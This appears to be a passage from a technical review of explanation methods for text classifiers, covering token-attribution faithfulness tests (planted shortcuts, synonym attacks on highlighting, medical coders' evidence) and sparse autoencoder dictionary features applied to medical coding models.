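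Attention also did well on a different kind of test, in machine translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attribution scores from a trained model into the attention layers of a new one and measured how much its translations improved. Attention was among the three most helpful methods, ahead of Integrated Gradients and most other gradient methods. However, the researchers computed the scores with access to the target translation, and found that attention scores were the easiest for a similar network to reproduce. Scores may therefore do well on this test because their form is convenient, whether or not they are faithful.

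### Shortcuts planted in the training data

The cleanest tests use models for which researchers already know the right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to copies of real texts and let those words determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word gives away the label.
- A word gives away the label only if a certain other word is also present.
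- Two words are present, and their order gives away the label.

The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers then checked that the model had learned the rule. On new texts with the shortcut, it was almost 100% accurate, while a model trained only on the original data was 50% accurate, the same as guessing. The planted words must therefore have decided the prediction, and a faithful method should rank them at the top.

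The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over three datasets and the three kinds of shortcut. The results for Integrated Gradients and LIME come from the settings that worked best on each model.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, overall size | 98% | 61% |
| LIME | 83% | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | 65% | 88% |
| Gradient times input | 44% | 82% |
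| Gradient, average value | 42% | 35% |

The best method for BERT ranked second to last for the LSTM. A method could also find easy shortcuts but miss harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every one-word shortcut, but when the shortcut required two words, it found only 35% of the planted words in long movie reviews.

Details that users seldom think about made as much difference as the choice of method. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, which software has to reduce to one score. Using the list's overall magnitude gave 98% on BERT, while using the average gave 42%, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. The choice of baseline also affected Integrated Gradients. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, it found 44% of the planted words in BERT, no better than gradient times input. It did better with BERT's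 own mask token as the baseline.

Each result comes from a single training run, and shortcuts this clear-cut are probably easier to find than most real ones. Missing them therefore counts heavily against a method, but a method that finds them may still fail when a prediction depends on many words that each contribute a little.

### Changing the highlighting but not the prediction

If a model makes similar predictions for two nearly identical texts, the explanations should also be similar. Ivankay and colleagues tested this with a program that swaps words for near-synonyms. The program first finds the words whose removal changes the highlighting most. For each of these words, it tries substitutes with the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the highlighting most without changing the predicted label. It needs access to the model's outputs and token scores, but not its internals.

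In a news item about Romania's efforts to attract an American military base, for example, the program changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". The probability of the label "World" fell from 0.99 to 0.97, but the Integrated Gradients scores of the two versions had a correlation of −0.07. The attack also worked against plain gradients and attention, and on every type of model in the study, including BERT.

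This evidence is weaker than it looks because Clinton and Rumsfeld are not synonyms. A model can reach the same label from different words, and a faithful explanation should then change. The attacks do show that a highlight can depend on details of wording that a reader would ignore.

In *DARE* (2023), Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard trained biomedical classifiers to resist such attacks, which reduced the estimated fragility of the highlighting by 40% to 60%. But stable highlighting isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable whether or not that word drove the prediction.

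Retraining a model can also change which parts of the input are highlighted. Shen and colleagues retrained speech classifiers and found that copies that nearly always gave the same answers typically shared no more than about half of their top-scoring parts when the methods scored the audio in fine detail. Here too, the copies may have learned to use different cues.

### Highlights judged against coders' evidence

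In medical coding, Edin and colleagues compared highlighted tokens with the evidence professional coders had marked in 61 discharge summaries. The F1 score in the table combines the share of highlighted tokens that coders had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Method | F1, standard training | F1, trained on coders' evidence |
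| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 |

AttInGrad, the paper's own method, multiplies each attention weight by the size of the token's gradient-times-input score, so a token needs a sizable value on both to rank high. With standard training, AttInGrad reduced the share of cases with no highlighted tokens from 21.1% to 3.0%.

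Training on the coders' evidence helped attention a lot but barely helped the gradient methods. If the training had taught the model to use better evidence, all the methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mainly corrected a defect in attention as an explanation.

Punctuation accounts for part of that defect. Ignoring tokens without letters or digits raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2 and left gradient times input unchanged. Across the ten runs, attention's comprehensiveness was lower when it placed more such tokens in its top five (a correlation of about −0.86). This bears on the puzzle of the highlighted "and", because it suggests that deleting such tokens changes the prediction relatively little. If so, the highlight is misleading as a claim about the input words, even if the embedding at that position matters. The evidence is only suggestive,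 because each run is a different model and unscaled scores can't be compared reliably across models. The same problem affects the paper's claim that AttInGrad on a specially trained model is more faithful than attention on the model trained with coders' evidence. The paper's comparisons of methods on the same model are more reliable.

Beckh and colleagues examined the best of these models in more detail in 2025. Agreement with coders can understate the quality of the highlights. When a highlight shared no tokens with the coders' evidence, its wording still matched in about half of cases, often because the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Agreement can also overstate their quality. The models highlighted "ACE", a type of blood-pressure drug, as evidence for hypertension, and "anxiety" as evidence for depression, words that may well have influenced the model but do not justify the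 code.

The test also has a problem with which predictions it covers. In 212 of the 586 cases, the better-matching model gave the code a probability below 0.5 and so would not have suggested it. The test left out codes that the model suggested wrongly, because coders had marked no evidence for them, but those are the cases where a coder most needs a good explanation. Models were more likely to miss a code when they highlighted only a few words for it, which could help in practice.

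### Training a network to highlight

Researchers can train a second network to highlight tokens instead of computing scores from an existing model. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained one that gives each token a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by it. Training rewards the network when the classifier still succeeds on the highlighted part and becomes uncertain on the rest, and also favors small, continuous highlights.

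The method is meant for text, but the experiment used DNA sequences. With the highlighting applied, accuracy at identifying an organism's genus fell only from 72% to 70%. When the researchers inverted the highlighting, it fell to 6%. But two thirds of the tokens had values above 0.5, so the highlights were not very selective. When the researchers rounded every value to 0 or 1, as plain highlighting would, accuracy fell to 41%, so much of the good result depended on partly dimmed tokens. Because the training goals closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, good results on those scores are weak evidence of faithfulness.

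### Which failures are general

Several failures are specific to particular methods. Highlighted punctuation is mainly a problem with attention. Predictable words get near-zero scores when a masked language model chooses the replacement words. Averaged gradients, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, did poorly because of settings that users can change.

None of the methods in the shortcut tests was reliable on both BERT and the LSTM for every kind of shortcut, so a good result on one model is little reason to trust the method on another. Most of these results come from models far smaller than current ones, so the rankings of methods may not carry over. The tests also have problems that do not depend on model size. Deleting tokens produces texts unfamiliar to the model, and agreement with experts measures how plausible an explanation seems, not whether the highlighted tokens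 drove the prediction.

In a test on BERT where the order of two planted words determined the label, the best gradient method ranked both words at the top almost every time. The highlighting correctly showed which words mattered, but it could not show that their order mattered.

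## How dictionary features are extracted and linked to a prediction

To explain a prediction with dictionary features, researchers must train the dictionary, work out what each feature responds to, and measure which features affected the prediction. Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeded.

### From images to language models

The mathematics comes from research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, modeled cells in the visual cortex by describing images as sums of patterns. Their set of patterns was overcomplete, meaning it had more patterns than the images had dimensions. Many combinations of patterns could therefore describe the same image, so their method favored sparse combinations, which use only the patterns needed to describe it.

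In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used a sparse autoencoder to turn the 300 numbers in each word's embedding into 1,000, most of them zero. To test whether the new dimensions made sense, they took the four words with the highest values on a dimension, mixed in a word that didn't belong, and asked people to spot it. People succeeded 68% of the time with the new dimensions and 23% of the time with the original GloVe embeddings, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

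In one version, "remote" had high values on both a dimension about villages and one about buttons and keyboards. Each word had the same embedding in every text, so both meanings were always present. The embeddings inside a language model depend on context, so a dictionary could show which meaning the model represented in a particular sentence. Token scores can't do this, as the "discharge" example from a clinical note showed.

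*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) starts instead from concepts that a user chooses. To find a direction for "striped" in an image classifier, the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two groups produce inside the image classifier. The concept's direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups. Even a random set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and kept only concepts with consistent results. Each direction has a name from the start, but the method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

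In 2023, two groups trained sparse autoencoders on the internals of language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied embeddings between the layers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied the 512 neurons of a very small single-layer model. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries they trained on these neurons had between 512 and 131,072 features, some much more specific than that neuron, such as one for DNA sequences and another for Arabic script.

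### Superposition in two dimensions

Both groups hoped to undo superposition, in which a model stores more features than its embedding has dimensions. An embedding of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so some features' directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a bit of the others, an error called interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so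 spaces with many dimensions have far more room. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A smaller example shows what a dictionary has to do. Suppose a model stores three features in two numbers, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), h₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Let h₁ stand for conjunctions, h₂ for failed wound healing and h₃ for medication. In some note, the embedding of "and" is

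x = 0.2h₁ + 2h₂ = (−0.8, 1.732).

Neither number means anything by itself. Suppose the classifier scores the wound code with the dot product of x and h₂, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. This gives the logit, which the model then converts into a probability. Any two different directions here have a dot product of −0.5, so

logit = 0.2 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = −0.1 + 2 = 1.9.

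The wound feature contributes 2 and the conjunction feature −0.1. The −0.1 is interference caused only by the overlap between the two directions, so it does not mean that the model treats conjunctions as evidence against a wound infection.

The amounts can't be worked out from x and the three directions alone. The directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to every amount leaves x unchanged. For example, 0.2, 2 and 0 give the same embedding as 1.2, 3 and 1. If the amounts can't be negative and their total has to be as small as possible, only the first answer remains. Sparsity is therefore an assumption used to choose among answers that fit the embedding equally well. A sparse method would return 0.2, 2 and 0 even if the model had combined 1.2, 3 and 1.

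### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and the amounts together. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes an activation for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from the activations:

encoder: c = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)

decoder: x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

Here c is the list of activations, dₖ is the direction of feature k, and m is the number of features, normally much larger than the number of dimensions. The matrix W and the offsets b and e are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

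‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m)

over a large number of embeddings. The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for every bit of activation and so favors descriptions with few active features. Each direction has length 1. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Before any training, a natural guess for the encoder is to take the dot product of x with each direction and then apply ReLU. This recovers the feature exactly if only one is present. For the embedding 2h₂, the dot products are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU removes the two that come from interference. For the embedding of "and", the dot products are −0.8, 1.9 and −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0, 1.9 and 0. The encoder loses the conjunction feature and slightly underestimates the wound feature. The rebuilt embedding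 is 1.9h₂ = (−0.95, 1.645), and the reconstruction error is (0.15, 0.087).

The rebuilt embedding still gives exactly the right logit, 1.9. A dictionary can therefore reproduce the model's output but divide it wrongly among the features.

Training can improve the encoder. With the weights (1, 0.577) for h₁ and (0, 1.155) for h₂, it would recover the correct values of 0.2 and 2. But the same weights would miss h₁ in the embedding 0.2h₁ + 2h₃. No single set of weights works for every pair of features, though slower methods that search for the best sparse description of each embedding could recover them all. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can be trained on billions of examples with relatively little compute, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access.

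*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoding method of a specified kind can still recover each one accurately enough. Whether features meet this definition therefore depends on the kind of method specified. For example, when two features share one dimension, a method with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear method leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

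### L1, TopK and other ways to get sparsity

The L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so it also shrinks the activations of features that are present. With the three directions fixed and α = 0.1, the best description of "and" is 0.1h₁ + 1.9h₂ instead of the true 0.2h₁ + 2h₂. With α = 0.2, it is 1.8h₂, and the conjunction feature h₁ disappears. Weak features lose the largest share of their activation, although a weak feature can matter if the classifier gives it a large weight.

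TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly and the activations that remain are not shrunk. However, every token gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a rare diagnosis. With k = 1, the best description of "and" is 1.9h₂, which again leaves out the conjunction.

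*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) lists 13 variants of the basic design, several of them based on TopK. Subramanian and colleagues had already rejected the L1 penalty in 2017. They objected that it doesn't depend on how activity is spread over the dimensions, so it penalizes a dimension that is zero for every word no more than two dimensions that are each zero for half the words. They instead limited activations to the range from 0 to 1 and penalized both dimensions that were too active on average and values in the middle of the range.

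All of these dictionaries leave some reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues measured its effect by running the model on the reconstructed activations. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 features, preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token, and their largest preserved 94.5%. The effect may be larger for a given document, because the missing part could contain what mattered for a particular label.

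A deeper problem is that the training goal does not involve the model's output. A direction can be useful for rebuilding embeddings because it is common in the data, even if the later layers don't use it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained dictionaries by running the rest of the model on the rebuilt embedding and penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities.

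Researchers compared three dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that preserved its performance about equally well. The ordinary dictionary needed an average of 69 active features per token, while one trained on the model's outputs needed 28. But the output-trained dictionary changed the embeddings in later layers much more, so the model may have reached the same output through different computations. A third dictionary, trained to match the later layers as well as the outputs, needed 37 features and largely avoided this problem. Its training goal seems the most sensible for explaining predictions, although training on outputs took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training.

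### PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization

Older methods also split embeddings into components. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. In their standard forms, neither returns more directions than the embedding has dimensions, so in the example they would return two directions for three features. Non-negative matrix factorization has no such limit, but it requires data without negative numbers, such as the counts of words occurring together that earlier researchers used it on. Embeddings contain negative numbers, so it does not apply to them directly.

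Cunningham and colleagues compared how well a language model could describe the features that different methods found. In the early layers, sparse autoencoders did far better than PCA, ICA, random directions and single dimensions of the embedding. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer sparse autoencoders had almost no advantage. This is a reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' medical coding dictionary, which they apply to the last layer, though the two studies used quite different models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the test may be unfair to features in late layers, which are often easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them.

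### Dictionaries for tokens and for whole texts

A model produces one embedding per token, but many classifiers combine these into a single embedding for the whole text before they predict a label. Researchers can train a dictionary on either the token embeddings or the combined embeddings.

A token-level dictionary gives each position its own list of active features. It can show that "and" carried information about a wound while the next word carried something else. The drawback is that a 2,000-token note with 30 active features per token has 60,000 activations, and someone has to decide which ones to report.

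A text-level dictionary gives one short list of features for the whole document. If the classifier takes the same embedding as input, these features link directly to the prediction. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for dictionaries of this kind than for dictionaries trained on a language model's activations. That may be partly because the topic of a document is easier to describe than the role of one token. A text-level feature has no position in the document, so a coder cannot use it to locate a passage.

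Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, connect the two levels for models that average their token embeddings. If zₜₖ is the activation of feature k at token t, and the dictionary rebuilds the embeddings well, the embedding s of a sentence with T tokens is approximately

s = z̄₁d₁ + z̄₂d₂ + …, where z̄ₖ = (z₁ₖ + z₂ₖ + … + z_Tₖ)/T.

In other words, averaging the embeddings also averages the activations. Every feature of the sentence then has a list of the tokens it came from. Tehenan and colleagues score a feature's contribution to the sentence embedding as

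z̄ₖ × (dₖ · s).

In the main model, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed little. This score measures a feature's share of the embedding, not of a prediction. For a linear classifier with weights w, replacing s with w in the formula would give the feature's contribution to the label.

The study is a proof of concept. Its dictionary had only 64 features, fewer than the embedding's dimensions, and the training used grammatical labels to steer what the features represented. The average also hides how a feature's activation was distributed across the tokens. In a sentence of 20 tokens, an activation of 2 at one token and 0 at the rest gives the same average as an activation of 0.1 at every token.

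Training a dictionary on the averaged embeddings is not equivalent to averaging the token-level activations, because it applies ReLU after the averaging instead of before. For example, if a text has three tokens with the embeddings 2h₁, 2h₂ and 2h₃, a token-level dictionary finds all three features, but a text-level dictionary finds none because the embeddings average to (0, 0). Real embeddings have many more dimensions and would rarely cancel completely, but averaging can easily obscure a feature that is active at only one token in a long note.

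### How a feature gets its description

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually take these steps:

- Run the model on a large collection of texts and record the feature's activation at every token.
- Collect the passages where the activation is highest.
- Ask a language model to summarize what these passages have in common.
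- Give only the summary to a language model, have it predict the feature's activations on other passages, and correlate the predictions with the actual values.

The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries had mixed scores. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the predictions based on it were slightly worse than chance. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that these scores also depend on the language model that makes the predictions. A low score may mean that this model failed to apply a good description.

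The passages where a feature is most active can be misleading. In Bricken and colleagues' data, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens where the Arabic feature was strongly active, but only 25% of those where it was barely active. A description based on the top passages therefore fits weak activations much less well, and a feature may well be only moderately active in a given clinical note. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues tested features on samples from the whole range of activations.

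Descriptions can also be true but too broad. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts. Describing any of them as "the word 'the'" would be correct but would leave out the contexts that distinguish it. Feldhus and Kopf report that language models tend to write overly general summaries, and that the results vary with the prompt and the model. People make mistakes too. Tehenan and colleagues say in one place that a feature responds to adjectives and in another that it responds to adverbs.

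Researchers can instead describe a feature by its effects. In a model that predicts the next word, they can list the words that the feature makes more likely. Shu and colleagues cite evidence that such descriptions are more useful for controlling a model than those based on input texts. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a list of the labels that the feature raises or lowers. This would be circular as an explanation, because a coder would learn nothing from "The model predicted a wound infection because of a feature that raises wound infection."

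If a feature has one clear meaning, a description of it based on input texts should also predict which tokens it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues tested this by giving a language model such a description and asking whether the feature would make a particular token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A feature can affect a prediction even if its description is wrong. Suppose a feature responds to all complications of abdominal surgery, but is named "failure of wound healing" because its top passages happen to be about wounds. Removing the feature would lower the probability of the wound code by the same amount as if the name were right, because the experiment tests only the feature's direction. Shi and colleagues also note that the network may not use a feature even if its description is good. An explanation therefore needs evidence for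 both the description and the effect.

### Ablation, gradients and classifier weights

Ablation, which is leave-one-out applied to features, is the most direct way to measure a feature's effect. In the example, removing 2h₂ from "and" leaves 0.2h₁. The logit falls from 1.9 to −0.1, so the wound feature's effect is 2. The untrained encoder estimated the activation as 1.9, so the effect measured with it would be 1.9.

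Subtracting one feature leaves the reconstruction error in the embedding, so the model still has the information that the dictionary did not capture. Some researchers instead run the model on the rebuilt embedding, with and without the feature. That comparison is cleaner, but it tests a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that responds only to apostrophes. This lowered the score of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, as expected for possessives and contractions like "let's". Their dictionary had other features for the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Bricken and colleagues also found several features for Arabic script, one of which was active on a common prefix where the main feature sometimes was not. When several features represent related information, removing only one can make that information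 look less important than it is.

Gradients are cheaper, because one backward pass covers every feature. Kim and colleagues compute

S = ∇f(x) · d,

where f is the score for a class and d is the concept's direction. They then report the share of the class's examples for which S is positive. For zebras and stripes, this is the share of zebra pictures in which a little more "striped" would raise the zebra score. It describes the class as a whole and ignores how large the effect is.

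To estimate a feature's effect in one document, researchers can multiply the gradient by the feature's activation. For the logit in the example, this gives 1 × 2 = 2, the same as ablation, but the two methods give different results for the probability. The logistic function converts a logit of 1.9 to a probability of 0.87 and a logit of −0.1 to 0.48, so ablation lowers the probability by 0.39. The gradient estimate is only 0.23, because the curve is flatter at 0.87 than it is between 0.48 and 0.87. Gradients are therefore best for choosing which features to test by ablation.

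The third way to link features to a prediction is to use the classifier's own weights. If the classifier multiplies the embedding by a list of weights w, then feature k adds w · dₖ to the logit per unit of activation. The weights in the example are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. They require no document and no extra runs of the model, so they describe each feature's effect on each label across all documents. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues argued that dimensions should be readable because those with large weights sway the prediction, so explaining it requires knowing what they mean.

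A weight shows what a feature would do if it were active, so explaining a particular prediction requires the feature's activation as well. Bricken and colleagues add that weights can also exaggerate a feature's role when its effect is too small to matter, or when the feature occurs only where other features have already ruled out the outputs it favors. Weights give a feature's exact effect only when the rest of the model is linear, and they can miss most of that effect when several layers separate the dictionary from the output.

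### Naming the feature and the tokens

In a model with label attention, a feature's effect also depends on where it is active. If the attention weights stay fixed and the final component is linear, the contribution of feature k at position i to the logit is

aᵢ × sᵢₖ × (w · dₖ),

which is the attention weight times the activation times the classifier weight. Suppose "and" from the example has an attention weight of 0.6, "dehiscence" has a weight of 0.3 and the embedding h₂, and "daily" has a weight of 0.1 and the embedding h₃. The contributions are then:

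| Position | Conjunctions (h₁) | Failed wound healing (h₂) | Medication (h₃) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "and" | −0.06 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.14 |
| "dehiscence" | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "daily" | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.06 | 1.50 | −0.05 | 1.39 |

The last column is a token explanation, which again puzzlingly attributes most of the prediction to "and". The bottom row is a feature explanation, which gives a sensible reason but doesn't show the coder where in the text to look. The entry of 1.20 resolves both problems by showing that the model predicted the code mainly because the embedding at "and" represented failed wound healing. With a real dictionary, the table would also need a column for the reconstruction error.

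Ablation can give different numbers from the table because removing the wound feature changes the embeddings, which can change the attention weights. The result also depends on whether the researcher removes the feature at one position or everywhere. In this example, with the attention weights fixed, the logit would fall by 1.20 if the feature were removed only at "and" and by 1.50 if it were removed from the whole note.

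Even a complete table covers only the last step of the computation. Its rows are positions in the last layer, and the wound information at "and" came from other words. A researcher can find those words by applying a token attribution method to the feature instead of the label. For example, they can delete "dehiscence" from the note and measure how much the wound feature's activation at "and" falls. The coder would then have a reason for the label, the position where the model represented it, and the words in the note that it came from.

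## Medical coding, where the two were compared directly

Wu and colleagues compared dictionary features with token explanations on the same medical coding predictions. Their method, AutoCodeDL, lists the dictionary features at each token that label attention highlights. In *DILA* (2024), the same three researchers, Wu, Wu and Sun, made the features part of the classifier by using them to compute the attention weights.

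### How AutoCodeDL explains a code

The model combines a 110-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, trained on medical text, with label attention for 3,681 codes. The notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. Wu and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on embeddings from 38,427 notes and tested them on 8,750 others. Each has 6,144 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the embedding. One uses the L1 penalty, and the other uses the penalties from SPINE, the 2017 method for word embeddings. When the model ran on embeddings rebuilt by the autoencoders, its F1 score fell only from 0.262 to 0.258 with L1 and to 0.260 with SPINE.

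Before explaining any predictions, the researchers make a reference table from a sample of the test notes. For each feature, it lists the tokens where the feature is most active and the codes whose probability falls most when they subtract the feature from a token's embedding. Explaining a prediction then takes three steps:

- Label attention picks the tokens with the highest weights for the code. In the tests, these were the top 5% of tokens in the note.
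- The autoencoder splits the last-layer embedding of each of these tokens into features.
- The reference table supplies the typical tokens and codes for each feature.

Some entries in the table are easy to read. The top tokens for one feature all refer to atrial fibrillation, either in full or as "afib". Other entries have no visible theme.

The dictionary entry for the feature in the "and" example only weakly supports its name, "failure of wound healing". The feature's activation is 0.277 at "dehiscence" and 0.276 at "and", but it is almost as high, between 0.272 and 0.275, at "first", "sex", "service" and "name", which look like headings and placeholders for removed names. The eleven codes in the entry include three for surgical wounds that reopened, but not 998.59, the code in the example. The feature may activate in notes about such wounds regardless of the token. The entry comes from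 an earlier autoencoder, which Wu and colleagues replaced because they thought it was poorly trained, so the paper's opening example is not evidence for or against the final dictionaries.

### Removing features and removing tokens

The main test resembles comprehensiveness, except that the researchers remove part of an embedding instead of a word. For each note, they take the code with the highest probability and remove features from the tokens highlighted for that code. They divide the fall in the code's probability by the total change in the probabilities of all other codes. A high ratio means the removal mainly affected the chosen code.

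| Removed at the highlighted tokens | Fall for the target code | Total change for other codes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 features | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| SPINE features | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| PCA components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| Whole embeddings | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Single dimensions | 0.575 | 2.105 | 0.273 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.901 | 0.002 |

The ratio for L1 features is only 3% higher than for whole embeddings, and the paper gives no margins of error. PCA, which uses no sparse dictionary, did about as well as SPINE. The conference version of Wu and colleagues' paper gives a fall of 0.678 for whole embeddings, which would make the advantage of features much larger, but this is probably a misprint. Both versions give the ratio as 0.316, which fits a fall of 0.834, and 0.678 is the whole-embedding result from an earlier round of experiments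 in the appendix.

The choice of tokens mattered far more than the choice between features and whole embeddings. Removing L1 features from every token in the note reduced the ratio from 0.326 to 0.005. Some drop is inevitable, because changing the whole note disturbs more codes, but the size of this one suggests that AutoCodeDL gets most of its precision from label attention, the method it was meant to improve on.

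One result in the appendix does favor features. When the researchers removed only the most relevant feature from each highlighted token, the target code fell as far as when they removed the whole embedding, so a single feature per token was enough to account for the prediction. However, the other codes also changed almost as much as when they removed the whole embedding, so the feature was hardly more specific to the target code.

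An accurate feature can have a low ratio. The appendix lists eleven codes for a feature about depression, most of them for depression and other mood disorders. Removing an accurate depression feature should lower the model's predictions for many of these codes together, which reduces the ratio.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, a form of sufficiency, by replacing each highlighted embedding with the contribution of its feature alone. The target code lost 0.143 with L1 features and 0.462 with SPINE features. It lost nothing when the whole embeddings of the highlighted tokens were kept, so tokens did clearly better than features on this test. But random vectors did slightly better still, which makes the test hard to trust. Wu and colleagues call its results mixed.

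Both tests change embeddings at the last layer and leave the words of the note in place, so they can't show whether tracing the prediction back to the input would have attributed it to "dehiscence" instead of "and".

### The stop-word test

The paper's abstract says that dictionary features reveal the hidden meanings of more than 90% of medically irrelevant tokens. This figure comes from a test on stop words:

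- The researchers collect 12,891 stop words that label attention marked as highly relevant to some code.
- For each one, they find the features that are most active in its embedding, defined as those above the 96.5th percentile.
- They look up the ten codes that the reference table lists for each of these features.
- The method succeeds if the code for which attention highlighted the stop word is on one of the lists.

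The first results column in the table below gives the published scores. The other two come from variants of the test, also in the paper.

| Method | Main test | Lists made from blank input | Earlier round, stricter cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 features | 91% | 55% | 79% |
| SPINE features | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| Single dimensions | 61% | 26% | 33% |
| PCA | 53% | 32% | 39% |
| ICA | 40% | 29% | 35% |
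| Random directions | 37% | 26% | 30% |

The main test may be partly circular. The researchers built the reference table from every token in a set of test notes (8,000 notes according to the main text, 1,600 according to the appendix), and the paper doesn't mention using separate notes for the stop words. For example, if removing a feature from one particular "and" lowers the probability of the wound code, the code goes on that feature's list. If the same "and" then appears in the test, the method succeeds because of an entry that this token produced.

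The variant with blank input avoids this problem. The researchers fed the model only padding, the filler that makes texts equally long, and raised one feature at a time to an activation of 50. They listed the codes whose probabilities rose most and repeated the stop-word test with these lists. SPINE features still scored 89%, but L1 features, which had the best result in the main test, fell to 55%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a dictionary can connect a highlighted stop word to the right code.

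In the same experiment, each of the 3,681 codes had at least one SPINE feature that, when raised on its own, increased the code's probability by at least 0.5. Random directions had the same effect. A large enough push in almost any direction seems to change the model's output, so steering a prediction with a feature does not show that the feature means anything.

The top-ten rule helps every method, but perhaps not equally. Each baseline has about 768 features, so up to 27 can be above the 96.5th percentile, which allows up to 270 guesses at the code. A dictionary with 6,144 features could have up to 215 above the cutoff and 2,150 guesses, although many lists would overlap. The real number is probably much lower because most dictionary features are inactive at any given token, but the paper does not report it. If fewer than 27 are typically active, the dictionaries had fewer guesses than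 the baselines, which makes their lead more impressive.

The cutoff affects the scores. In the earlier round, the researchers counted only features above the 99th percentile, and single dimensions scored 33%, compared with 61% in the later round. Single dimensions involve no training, so the whole increase must come from changes to the test. The dictionaries led by a wide margin in both rounds, so their advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would give each method the same number of guesses and use notes that played no part in making the lists.

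Even a perfect score would leave the feature descriptions untested, because a computer matches the features to codes and nobody has to understand what a feature represents. The test shows that the embedding at "and" contains information about a particular code, but not that a feature reveals the embedding's "hidden meaning" to a coder.

### Whether experts can recognize a feature

For this question the researchers adapted the intruder test from SPINE. An expert must spot a random token mixed in with the four that activate a feature most strongly, each shown with some surrounding text. Guessing would again succeed 20% of the time.

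A physician and a medical scientist in training judged samples of 100 features for most methods. A medical language model, OpenBioLLM 70B, took the same test on all the features.

| Method | Experts | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPINE features | 56% | 44% |
| L1 features | 49% | 46% |
| Single dimensions | 45% | 39% |
| ICA | 45% | 37% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |
| PCA | 41% | 29% |
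| Label attention | not tested | 58% |

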